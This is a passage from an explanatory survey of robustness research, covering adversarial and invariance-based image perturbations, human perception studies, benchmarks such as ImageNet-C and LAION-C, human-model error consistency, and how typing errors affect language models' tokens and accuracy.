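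A perfect distance measure would rate every change that preserves meaning as smaller than every change that alters it. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself. A program could use it to label any new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example, so researchers would have little need for the model they are testing.

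In their experiment, a program altered 100 small pictures of handwritten digits within an L-infinity limit of 0.4, and one of the researchers altered another 50 by hand. When 40 people labelled them, at least 70% agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the handmade ones.

The researchers then tested a classifier mathematically guaranteed to keep its original answer on at least 87% of test digits under any change within this limit. It kept its original answer for 96% of the automatic alterations, as guaranteed, but it matched people's labels on only 63% of them and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but it wrongly assumed that a change within the limit never alters the digit.

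Protecting networks against excessive sensitivity made excessive invariance more common. Tramèr and colleagues looked only at digits that people labelled differently after changes within a limit of 0.3. An ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of these digits, while a network adversarially trained for that limit agreed on none. Including small rotations and shifts in training helped somewhat, but networks trained for large changes still did worse than the ordinary one. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported that no method at that time reduced excessive invariance while preserving protection against excessive sensitivity.

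The conflict matters less when the limit is very small. A limit of 0.4 can turn a dark grey stroke almost white. The networks in the study by Reznik and colleagues had trained with a limit of 4/255, or about 0.016. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change within that smaller limit has an L2 size of at most 6.1, far below the 30 that disrupted people's answers. A small limit keeps most labels correct, but it also excludes the blurs, shifts and brightness changes that cameras produce.

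### What adversarial pictures do to people

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked whether people can tell what a network mistakes a picture for. In most of their eight experiments, they told people about a machine that sometimes gives surprising answers and asked them to guess its answer. The first experiment used abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Given the network's label and a random alternative, people chose the network's label 74% of the time, where chance was 50%. When they had to choose from 48 labels, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

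Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) pointed out in their reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, that a participant needed only two matches in 48 pictures to count as above chance, and that the analysis also counted half of those with exactly one match. By this method, 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the network. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of pictures, compared with 2% by chance, and none of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on most pictures.

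Dujmović and colleagues also ran new experiments in which people chose a label for each picture. One picture contained an orange curve that the network called a volcano, and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all look similar. With ten pictures and four similar options for each, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time. They were probably using colour and shape to rule out unsuitable labels, which is a much weaker ability than recognising the object the network reported.

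The abstract patterns had no original meaning to preserve, so Zhou and Firestone's experiments with altered photographs and digits are more relevant here. For photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, people picked the network's wrong label over a random one 73% of the time. Some patches looked like small versions of the object the network reported. For altered digits, people picked the network's label 16% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. These results don't show that people misread the pictures, because they could see a daisy and still guess that a machine would call it a jaguar. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could decipher very faint changes spread over a whole picture.

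In a Google DeepMind study, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) first briefly showed 38 people photographs and asked them to choose between two categories, such as dog and cat. The adversarial changes could move each pixel value by up to 32 of 255 levels. People's error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher than when the same pattern of changes appeared upside down.

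Later experiments used fainter changes and gave people unlimited time. Participants might see two nearly identical pictures of an omelette, one altered to make networks classify it as a cat and the other as a truck, and have to say which looked more like a cat. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, but that their choices matched the alteration slightly more often than chance.

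When no pixel value changed by more than 2 levels, people chose the answer favoured by the alteration in 52% of trials, while a network that had not been used to create the changes did so in 85.3%. These rates would be expected if people responded to the alteration in 4% of trials and the network in about 71%, with both guessing in the rest. The human effect was also small as measured by Cohen's d, the average effect divided by the standard deviation, which was about 0.2.

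A change can cause such a bias and still preserve meaning. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single pictures, the participants made relatively few errors even with changes of up to 16 levels. In that study's pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, a change of 16 levels can have an L2 size of up to 28. That is close to the size of 30 at which Gaziv and colleagues' participants performed at chance, although the pictures and viewing conditions differed. Two changes of similar size can therefore affect people very differently.

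### Measures that model human perception

Researchers have tried to replace raw distances with measures closer to human vision. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small matching windows of two pictures. For windows x and y, the score is

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

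where μ is average brightness, σ² is the variance of brightness and σₓᵧ measures how far the two windows vary together. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1.

SSIM handles the brightening example well. If a window's average brightness rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and its pattern stays the same, its score is 0.98. Hameed and György found that a limit based on SSIM produced better-looking adversarial pictures that adversarially trained classifiers still misclassified. But SSIM compares the windows point by point, so it handles movement badly. The shifted stripes score almost −1, the lowest possible value, because every black point now coincides with a white one.

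Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) measures how much a neural network's internal responses to two pictures differ. It takes responses from several layers and puts them on a common scale before comparing them, as *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains. Its designers set the weight of each response using a large collection of human similarity judgments. Two pictures can therefore count as similar under LPIPS even if their pixel values differ considerably.

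Similarity measures that use neural networks are also vulnerable to small changes in their inputs. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) started with pairs of pictures where people and the measures agreed on which was closer to a reference. Changes that people could not see often reversed the measures' rankings. *R-LPIPS* (2023) proposes a version of the LPIPS measure that is more resistant to such changes. But even a perfectly stable measure of visual similarity would not show whether the correct answer to a question about a picture had changed. Replacing one digit on a photographed price tag barely changes how the picture looks, but it changes the correct answer to "How much does it cost?"

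Unlike edit distance, text embeddings such as the sentence vectors that TextFooler compares can match a paraphrase to the original even when the two share few words. But they can also fail to distinguish "good" from "bad".

Scores for how well a caption fits a picture can also change in response to alterations that people consider irrelevant. Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, tested five programs that produce such scores. One, CLIPScore, turns the picture and the caption into vectors and compares their directions. Another is a judge based on GPT-5. They altered either the picture or the caption, and three people compared the two versions in each of 480 pairs. A majority considered both versions equally good in 96.6% of pairs.

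The programs' scores shifted anyway. Turning a picture upside down typically raised them by 6% to 8%, and moving the main object from the top left to the bottom right raised them by 7% to 9%. Caption wording also affected CLIPScore, which typically fell by about 7% for the same picture when the caption called an object "African" but rose by about 1% for "American" or "European".

Shifts of this size matter when two systems perform almost equally well. Agarwal and colleagues considered two captioning systems whose average CLIPScores differed by 0.7%. Moving the object changed which system scored higher in about 36% of comparisons.

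Their human check supports a narrower conclusion than full equivalence of meaning. "A cheap car" and "an expensive car" may fit the same photograph equally well but differ in meaning. Similarly, a picture turned upside down still matches the caption "There is a dog", but no longer matches one that describes which object is on top.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested a correction that measures how much a score shifts under known harmless changes and subtracts part of that shift. It roughly halved the unwanted shifts and preserved agreement with other caption measures. The correction works only for kinds of change that someone has already tested, so people still have to decide which changes are harmless, just as they had to set the limits for visual change.

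## Do image models now recognise distorted pictures as well as people do?

The best image models now match or beat people's accuracy on many kinds of distorted picture, but people still do better on some, especially blurred ones. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested models and people on six unfamiliar distortions. The best model got 67.5% right, compared with 55.2% for the best human scores. Models also tend to miss different pictures from people, so a model can equal people's accuracy and still fail on pictures that people find easy.

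### ImageNet-C and its scoring

For several years the usual test was ImageNet-C, the set of fifteen distortions that Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019. It has four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

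Most of these distortions imitate something that happens to real cameras. Zoom blur, for example, occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object. A program applies each distortion at five severities to ImageNet's validation photographs, which gives 75 altered versions of each one. Some details vary at random, such as the pattern of the fog, so they differ between photographs. Researchers are not supposed to train a model on these distortions before testing it, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well models handle distortions that were not in their training data.

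Fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates are hard to compare across distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For each distortion,

corruption error = model's error rates summed over the five severities / AlexNet's error rates summed over the five severities

The mean corruption error is the average over all fifteen distortions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%. On clean pictures it made only 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), so its improvement over AlexNet was much smaller on distorted pictures.

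A second score, the relative corruption error, compares how much accuracy each model loses when pictures are distorted. Suppose fog raises AlexNet's average error rate from 40% to 80% and a newer network's from 20% to 64%. The newer network makes fewer errors in fog, so its corruption error is 64/80, or 80%. But its error rate rose by 44 points while AlexNet's rose by 40, so its relative corruption error is 44/40, or 110%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks, where newer models were more accurate on distorted pictures mainly because they were more accurate on all pictures.

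Neither score includes human data. Xu and colleagues object that dividing by the errors of a single network, AlexNet, just replaces one arbitrary scale with another, since the result reflects that network's quirks.

ImageNet-C's five severities also leave gaps in the range of visual change. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured the visual change in ImageNet-C's pictures on the scale from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (all visual information lost). The motion-blur pictures covered only a third of that range, and hardly any of the Gaussian-noise pictures had a visual change below 0.5. Two versions of one network had almost the same accuracy on those noisy pictures, but one was clearly better when Shen and colleagues tested the whole range.

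### Why the distortions are no longer new

ImageNet-C was a reasonable test of unfamiliar distortions when most models learned from ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. Many newer models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, where blurry, grainy and heavily compressed ones are common. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a large public collection of web pictures, for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and easily found pictures with similar distortions.

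They also compared whole collections using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which uses a neural network's features to measure how much two sets of pictures differ. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their new test.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants to know if a model can recognise cars through frost can still use ImageNet-C, regardless of how the model learned to do it. But a high score no longer shows that a model can handle distortions that were not in its training data.

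### How models caught up between 2018 and 2021

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with three networks (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet) on twelve kinds of distortion, collecting 82,880 human answers. The networks matched people only on minor colour changes, such as turning a picture grey. People did slightly better at low contrast and much better with noise, blur and rotation. When the noise was strong, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle, while people's guesses stayed spread across the sixteen categories.

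Networks trained on one type of distortion consistently beat people at recognising pictures distorted that way, but they generalised poorly to other types. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on uniform noise, although the two look similar to people.

By 2021 the best models had caught up with people in accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models on the 17 datasets in modelvshuman, and the best ones beat people on 12. People were more robust on the other five, which contained blurred pictures, sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

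The largest gains came from training on 14 million to 940 million pictures instead of about one million. Adversarial training, which protects a network against small targeted changes, made networks worse at handling ordinary distortions. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees cut the accuracy of networks trained this way by 50%.

People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds in both studies, so the 2021 result shows that models had caught up with people's ability to recognise pictures at a glance.

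### Do models and people miss the same pictures?

Two observers with the same accuracy can fail on different pictures. Error consistency measures how far they fail on the same ones, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Suppose two observers each get 80 of 100 pictures right:

| | Second observer right | Second observer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First observer right | 70 | 10 |
| First observer wrong | 10 | 10 |

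They agree on 80 pictures, counting both those that they both got right and those that they both got wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would still agree on 68% of pictures on average, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The score is

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

which is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. A score of 1 means that the two observers fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance predicts.

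If the first observer is a person and the second is a model, the model missed 10 of the 80 pictures that the person recognised. It would have missed about 16 if their errors had been unrelated. The person could still recognise those 10 pictures, so the model's errors on them are failures on meaning-preserving perturbations, even though the two accuracies are equal.

The table shows some of the 2021 results, averaged over the distorted pictures.

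| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| AlexNet | about 1 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, put the error consistency between people at about 0.39. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match web pictures with their captions, came closest to that level. Noisy Student was nearly twice as accurate as AlexNet, but its mistakes were hardly more like people's than AlexNet's were.

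A model that is much more accurate than people can't reach a score of 1, because it gets some pictures right that they miss. But this limit is too high to explain Noisy Student's result. If a person gets 70% right and a model 83%, for example, the highest possible score is about 0.65.

The datasets also differed in a way the averages don't show. On the five where people were more robust, the more accurate models made more human-like mistakes, and a few came close to the human level on sketches. There was no such pattern on the other twelve.

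Most models made similar mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that models trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts, meaning features that happen to predict the label in those pictures. On edge drawings, two different networks trained on ImageNet had an error consistency of 0.68. Two networks of the same design had only 0.10 when one had trained on photographs repainted in the style of artworks. But on silhouettes the two pairs' scores were nearly equal (0.71 and 0.67), so the training pictures don't fully explain the similar mistakes.

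### LAION-C, a test with unfamiliar distortions

Li and colleagues designed LAION-C to replace ImageNet-C in tests of models trained on web pictures. Its six distortions are artificial so that models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

| Distortion | What the program does | Weakest to strongest level |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photograph of similar colour | Tile size 4 to 28 |
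| Glitched | Shifts random regions sideways and separates the colours | 4 to 20 regions |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture as short vertical strokes | 224 to 60 columns |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid | Changes of 50 to as much as 255 brightness levels |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the picture with circles, squares and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
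| Stickers | Pastes on small patches of other photographs | 100 to 1,200 patches |

The test has sixteen broad categories with 273 photographs in each. It applies six distortions to every photograph, each at five levels, which makes 131,040 pictures. Li and colleagues tested 58 image models, along with two general vision-language models, GPT-4o from OpenAI and Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google.

The human data consist of 11,400 answers from nineteen students. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a category. They earned a bonus for high accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five levels.

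| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best image model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 80.1 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 |

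The best model's lead comes entirely from the last three distortions. On the first three, the best person and the best model are close. People beat every model at the strongest level of Vertical Lines, although the best model is ahead on average.

These close results don't show whether people or models are better. Each person saw 600 pictures, 300 for each of two distortions, so the "best person" on each distortion is the best of about six people. With 300 pictures, chance can easily move a score by about 5 points either way. The overall figure of 55.2% averages the best scores on each distortion, and no single person achieved it. But the models' leads of 18 to 41 points on the last three distortions are much too large to be due to chance.

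Comparing a single model with the average person gives a clearer result. EVA02, a large image model trained partly on web pictures, beat the average person on all six distortions. Older networks did far worse, and one version of ResNet-50 got only 19.9% right overall. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50.2%) both beat the average person overall. Both date from 2024, and their developers have since released much stronger models.

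Rankings on LAION-C also differ from those on ImageNet-C. Among 40 models that did well on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two tests (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so about one in six pairs of models ranked in the opposite order on LAION-C.

### Can anyone solve the hardest pictures?

Low scores could simply mean that the distortions had destroyed all useful information. To check, Li and colleagues took a large model and trained it further on more than 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose on every one:

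| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

After training, the model's accuracy at the strongest level of Vertical Lines rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so those pictures still contained plenty of information. The strongest Mosaic pictures were harder, and the trained model got only 47.7% of them right. For Geometric Shapes and Stickers, the published results by level don't match the averages, so the size of the improvement is less certain.

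The experiment shows that a program can work out the label, which doesn't guarantee that the picture keeps its meaning for people. The stickers cover about 66% of the object at the weakest level and 92% at the strongest. Li and colleagues suggest that models do well on these pictures partly by using the remaining background. A model that answers "boat" because the picture shows water may be right without recognising the boat, and might fail if the boat were on a trailer.

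Another suggestion is that the EVA models learned to cope with hidden objects because their training included filling in hidden parts of pictures. That can't be the whole explanation, because BEiT, another model trained this way, got 43.8% right on Stickers but only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes.

LAION-C also includes many pictures that people can't recognise. Li and colleagues chose the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard image model would do no better than chance. A model can therefore raise its average by recognising pictures that people can't, an ability that tests of meaning-preserving perturbations aren't meant to measure.

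### A comparison over the whole range of visual change

Shen and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about models. They tested 21 models on 14 distortions, nine of them from ImageNet-C. Their 7,718 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among sixteen categories. They gave about 70,000 answers on distorted pictures and 50,000 on originals.

For each distortion, the researchers plotted accuracy against visual change, once for people and once for each model. The area under each curve is the average accuracy across all degrees of visual change from 0 to 1, weighted equally. They then calculated two scores.

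The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) measures how much of people's performance a model matches:

HMRI = 1 − (area by which people lead / area under the human curve)

If the area under the human curve is 0.8 and the area between the curves where people are more accurate than the model is 0.2, HMRI is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the model is at least as accurate as the average person at every degree of visual change.

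HMRI gives a model no credit for beating people elsewhere in the range. The Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) covers this:

MRSI = area by which the model leads / area under the model's curve

If the same model beats people at high visual change by an area of 0.05, the area under its curve is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.65, and its MRSI is 0.05/0.65, or about 0.08.

No model reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy. With Gaussian noise, the three best models passed people only when visual change exceeded 0.85, slightly above the level of around 0.8 at which people's accuracy starts to fall quickly. The gap between models and people was largest for blur, which fits the 2021 finding that people were more robust on blurred pictures.

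Even a small human lead in one part of the range brings the HMRI below 1, so a score below 1 doesn't mean that people are much better. The ordinary ResNet-50, though, was substantially worse than people, scoring 0.64 on one kind of blur, 0.57 on frosted-glass blur and 0.52 on frost. After further training on about 12,000 pictures with such distortions, it scored 0.83, 0.77 and 0.69, so much of its weakness came from unfamiliarity with the distortions.

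Models did better on prediction consistency. On Gaussian noise, the same three models matched or beat people throughout the range. When the visual change was small, all 21 models were more consistent than people.

Four types of noise affected people's accuracy in statistically indistinguishable ways, but at high visual change the models were more accurate with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise. A test with only one type of noise could therefore make a model look closer to people than it is in general.

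### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ in nearly every part of their design:

| | Li and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distortions | 6 artificial ones | 14 common ones |
| Models | 58 image models and 2 vision-language models | 21 image models |
| People | 19 in a laboratory | 7,718 online |
| Viewing time | 2.5 seconds | 200 milliseconds, then a mask |
| Main human standard | Best person | Average person |
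| Severity | Five levels | Whole range of visual change |
| Main result | Best models match or beat people | No model fully matches people |

Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so any explanation of the disagreement is an inference. Two of them probably don't explain it. In the LAION-C experiment, people had longer to look at each picture, and models were compared with the best person rather than the average one. Both features should have favoured people, yet models did better there.

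The choice of distortions is a more likely explanation. On Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, the best human scores average 64%, compared with 63% for EVA02. If LAION-C had contained only these three, Li and colleagues would probably have reported a tie. The models' large lead came from pictures in which shapes and patches hid the object or brightness varied sharply across the picture. Shen and colleagues included none of these distortions but tested several kinds of blur, where people are strongest.

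The answer also depends on how models are scored. Li and colleagues compare averages, so strong results at one distortion level can offset weak results at another. Under HMRI, a model has to do at least as well as people at every level. A model that is slightly worse than people on mildly distorted pictures but much better on severely distorted ones would beat people on average but fall short under HMRI.

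The choice of models probably explains some of the difference, since Li and colleagues tested more large models trained on web pictures. But Shen and colleagues did include at least one strong model, DINOv2-giant, which led the ImageNet-C rankings at the time.

Shen and colleagues' results are more relevant to tests of meaning-preserving perturbations, because they cover the mild and moderate levels of distortion at which people still recognise most objects. LAION-C gives better evidence about how models handle distortions that probably weren't in their training data.

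### Are models' mistakes becoming more human?

Li and colleagues found that the error consistency between models and people on LAION-C was no higher than in 2021, even though the best models were now more accurate than people. Only one person saw each altered picture, so the study could not measure how well people agree with one another on this test.

Xu and colleagues had such a figure, because they used the modelvshuman data, in which several people judged the same pictures. They tested 31 models of three kinds:

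- Convolutional networks, such as ResNet, apply small filters across the whole picture.
- Vision transformers cut the picture into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another.
- Vision-language models, such as CLIP, learn from pictures paired with text.

The researchers measured agreement by combining error consistency with a second score for how often two observers give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another. If two people typically score 0.4 with each other and a model scores 0.2 with people, the ratio is 0.5.

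No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. One person's failure to recognise a distorted picture predicts another person's failure better than it predicts any model's. On moderately distorted pictures, however, several models came close to people on the second score, so when a model and a person both failed, they often made the same mistake.

The ranking of the three kinds of model depended on how hard the pictures were for people. Xu and colleagues used the human difficulty scores to form near and far groups, then ranked the models separately in each.

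| Group | Closest to people | Least like people |
|---|---|---|
| Near (accuracy moderately lower) | Vision-language models and convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
| Far (accuracy much lower) | Vision-language models and vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

Vision transformers tended to be more accurate than convolutional networks on clean pictures, but their mistakes on mildly distorted pictures were less like people's. On heavily distorted pictures (the far group), this order reversed for blur and noise, where the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero. Averaging over all severities would hide the reversal.

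The three groups differed in training data as well as network design, so the result doesn't show that design causes the difference. Most of the convolutional networks and vision transformers were trained on ImageNet alone, while the vision-language models were trained on far more pictures, along with text. Xu and colleagues say the role of training remains unclear.

Chang Ortega and colleagues avoided this problem by training eleven versions of the same network that differed only in their training goal. One version was trained only to name objects, and another only to learn what pictures typically look like. The versions between these extremes made the most human-like mistakes on distorted pictures, which suggests that the training goal matters even when the design and data stay the same.

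Neither of these 2026 studies tested the leading commercial models. Their results show that a highly accurate model can still make different mistakes from people, but not how far today's best models still differ from them.

### Mild changes that cause large drops

A vision-language model also has to answer questions about a picture, which can require more detail than naming its main object. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested eleven such models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. It applied 42 kinds of alteration at three severities each, and seven with no severity levels, such as flipping the picture, for a total of 133 settings.

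They used 869 questions from MMBench, which mostly require looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which require more reasoning. When they removed the pictures, accuracy fell by about 47 points on MMBench but only 12 on MMMU-Pro, so many MMMU-Pro answers depended little on the picture. MMBench is therefore more useful for measuring the effect of distortion.

The table shows the average loss of accuracy on MMBench for nine of the models.

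| Alteration | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Strong darkening | 1.6 |
| Mild frosted-glass blur | 8.1 |
| Left-right flip | 6.9 |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 |
| Upside-down flip | 10.3 |

Depending on the model, between 64% and 90% of the mild alterations lowered the score by no more than one point. But the worst of the 133 settings lowered each model's score by between 26 and 34 points. The largest drops came from resizing the picture or stretching parts of it. Frosted-glass blur sometimes did more damage at the mild setting than at the stronger ones.

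Saxena and colleagues suggest that such alterations disrupt the small patches that these models divide a picture into. Darkening leaves the edges and shapes within each patch in place, whereas frosted-glass blur moves neighbouring pixels around. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

The benchmark has no human baseline. Saxena and colleagues chose the severities themselves, so "mild" describes how a picture looks to them, not how many questions people can still answer. A slight blur may leave a car easy to recognise but make a small label unreadable, so people would answer less accurately too.

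Some alterations can also change the right answer, as when a left-right flip reverses the answer to "Which person is on the left?" A model that answers correctly for the altered picture would then lose a point. To find out how much of each drop in score is a real failure, researchers would need to ask people the same questions about the altered pictures.

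## How much do language models lose on altered text that people still understand?

Language models usually lose several percentage points of accuracy, and sometimes much more, on questions that contain typing errors but that people can still read. When Romanou and colleagues added typing errors to six multiple-choice tests, the average score of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, fell from 78.6% to 74.4%. Losses tend to be larger for small models, for maths problems and for languages with less training data. Some of the lost points come from answers in the wrong format, so the scores can exaggerate how much the altered text impairs a model's comprehension.

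### What a misspelling does to the tokens

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the language model receives a number for each one. Suppose an invented tokenizer always takes the longest piece that fits, and its vocabulary contains "problem", "por", "ble" and all the single letters. It would produce these tokens:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| problem | problem |
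| porblem | por, ble, m |

Swapping two letters in "problem" replaces one token with three others. A reader can see that five of the seven letters are still in place, but the model receives only a number for each token and can't tell from those numbers that the tokens share any letters with "problem". It can connect them to the word only if it learned the connection in training, for example from text with misspellings.

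Adding a word like "um" also makes the text longer, but the other tokens stay the same. In a set of school maths problems, *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that misspelling one word in ten lengthened the average problem from 59 tokens to 62, with a 92% overlap with the original tokens. Adding filler lengthened it to 63, with a 99% overlap.

### What a model can still recover

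A model can use both the word's fragments and the surrounding words to interpret "porblem". In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested how much each contributes. They scrambled inner letters in long words, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", and gave the sentences to three of Meta's Llama models.

A language model updates a vector for every token at each of its layers. The researchers used cosine similarity to compare the vector of the scrambled word's last fragment with the vector of the intact word at each layer. The vectors were unrelated at the input, and their similarity generally rose in later layers as the model combined the fragments. They ended up nearly identical when a quarter of the inner letters were out of order, but their similarity reached only about 0.5 when all the inner letters were.

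Replacing the other words in the sentence with underscores made little difference. Sperduti and Moreo's language model, by contrast, nearly always chose correctly between words such as "form" and "from" using context alone, but it only had to choose among a few real words and could use the text on both sides of the gap. Llama models process text from left to right, so the words after "relatinioshp" cannot affect its vector, although they can still help the model answer a question later. The Llama experiment also used only words of at least ten letters, which have few plausible alternatives. Its result shows that word form is often enough for long words, but doesn't rule out that context is useful.

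A second experiment by Sperduti and Moreo suggests that unfamiliar spelling is a bigger problem than lost letter order. They trained three small models from scratch on Wikipedia. They used normal text for the first, text with the inner letters of each longer word in alphabetical order for the second (so "problem" was always "pbelorm"), and text with all the letters sorted for the third. The models' average scores on a standard set of language tasks were 0.712, 0.675 and 0.694, respectively.

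After four times as much training, the second model reached 0.709, while the third did not improve. The comparison favors the second model, because the model trained on normal text had no extra training. Still, a model can evidently do well with scrambled inner letters if they are always scrambled in the same way. For a model trained on normal text, each misspelling is a rare sequence of tokens.

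### How the damage spreads through the layers

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces six kinds of alteration through GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The model continued each of 300 Wikipedia passages. The table shows how much the continuation changed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

| Alteration | Rate of 5% | Rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 |
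| Keyboard typing errors | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.11 | 0.39 |

Changes to letters had the largest effect, but the rates of change are not equivalent. The 5% rate for letter changes applies to characters, so a five-letter word has about a 23% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95⁵). A different continuation also isn't necessarily worse, since a passage can continue in many sensible ways.

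The researchers also compared the model's vectors for the clean and altered passages at each layer. Similarity was lowest for random characters and typing errors and relatively high for shuffled tokens. However, extra fragments shift later words to new positions, so the comparison is often between vectors for different words, which may explain some of the low similarity.

Zhu and colleagues studied attention, the mechanism a model uses to combine information from different positions in a text. In four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), misspelled fragments often received a larger share of the attention than their share of the text. The researchers then tried to reverse the loss of accuracy in one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which had fallen by 34 points on 100 maths problems.

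- Restoring only the clean attention pattern made the loss 41% larger.
- Restoring only the vectors of the clean tokens recovered 56% of the loss.
- Restoring both recovered 71%.

The first result makes sense if the fragments carry the only remaining evidence of what the word was. Sending attention to the right place doesn't help when the information there is still wrong. Restoring both also recovered about half the loss in Mistral and Gemma models, but didn't clearly help a Qwen model.

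Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to broken tokens rather than extra length, but their direct test of this is weak. On 500 maths problems, Llama scored 69.4% on clean text, 66.2% with neutral padding, 64.2% with keyboard errors and 68.2% with swapped letters. Keyboard errors therefore did slightly more harm than padding of the same length, but swapped letters did less. In the main test, the same model lost 18 points to keyboard errors and 28 to swaps. Filler words hardly affected any of the four models, which is better evidence that length isn't the cause.

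### From broken translations to unscrambled sentences

Belinkov and Bisk (2018), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, reported that both artificial and natural errors disrupted translation systems. One of their remedies, as Sperduti and Moreo describe it, represented a word by the average of its letters' vectors, which makes "problem" and "porblem" identical. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4, a general-purpose model, could undo much heavier damage without a special design. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, introduced Scrambled Bench, which asks models to restore scrambled sentences and to answer questions about them. Even when every letter in every word was out of order, GPT-4 reduced the edit distance between the scrambled sentences and the originals by 95%.

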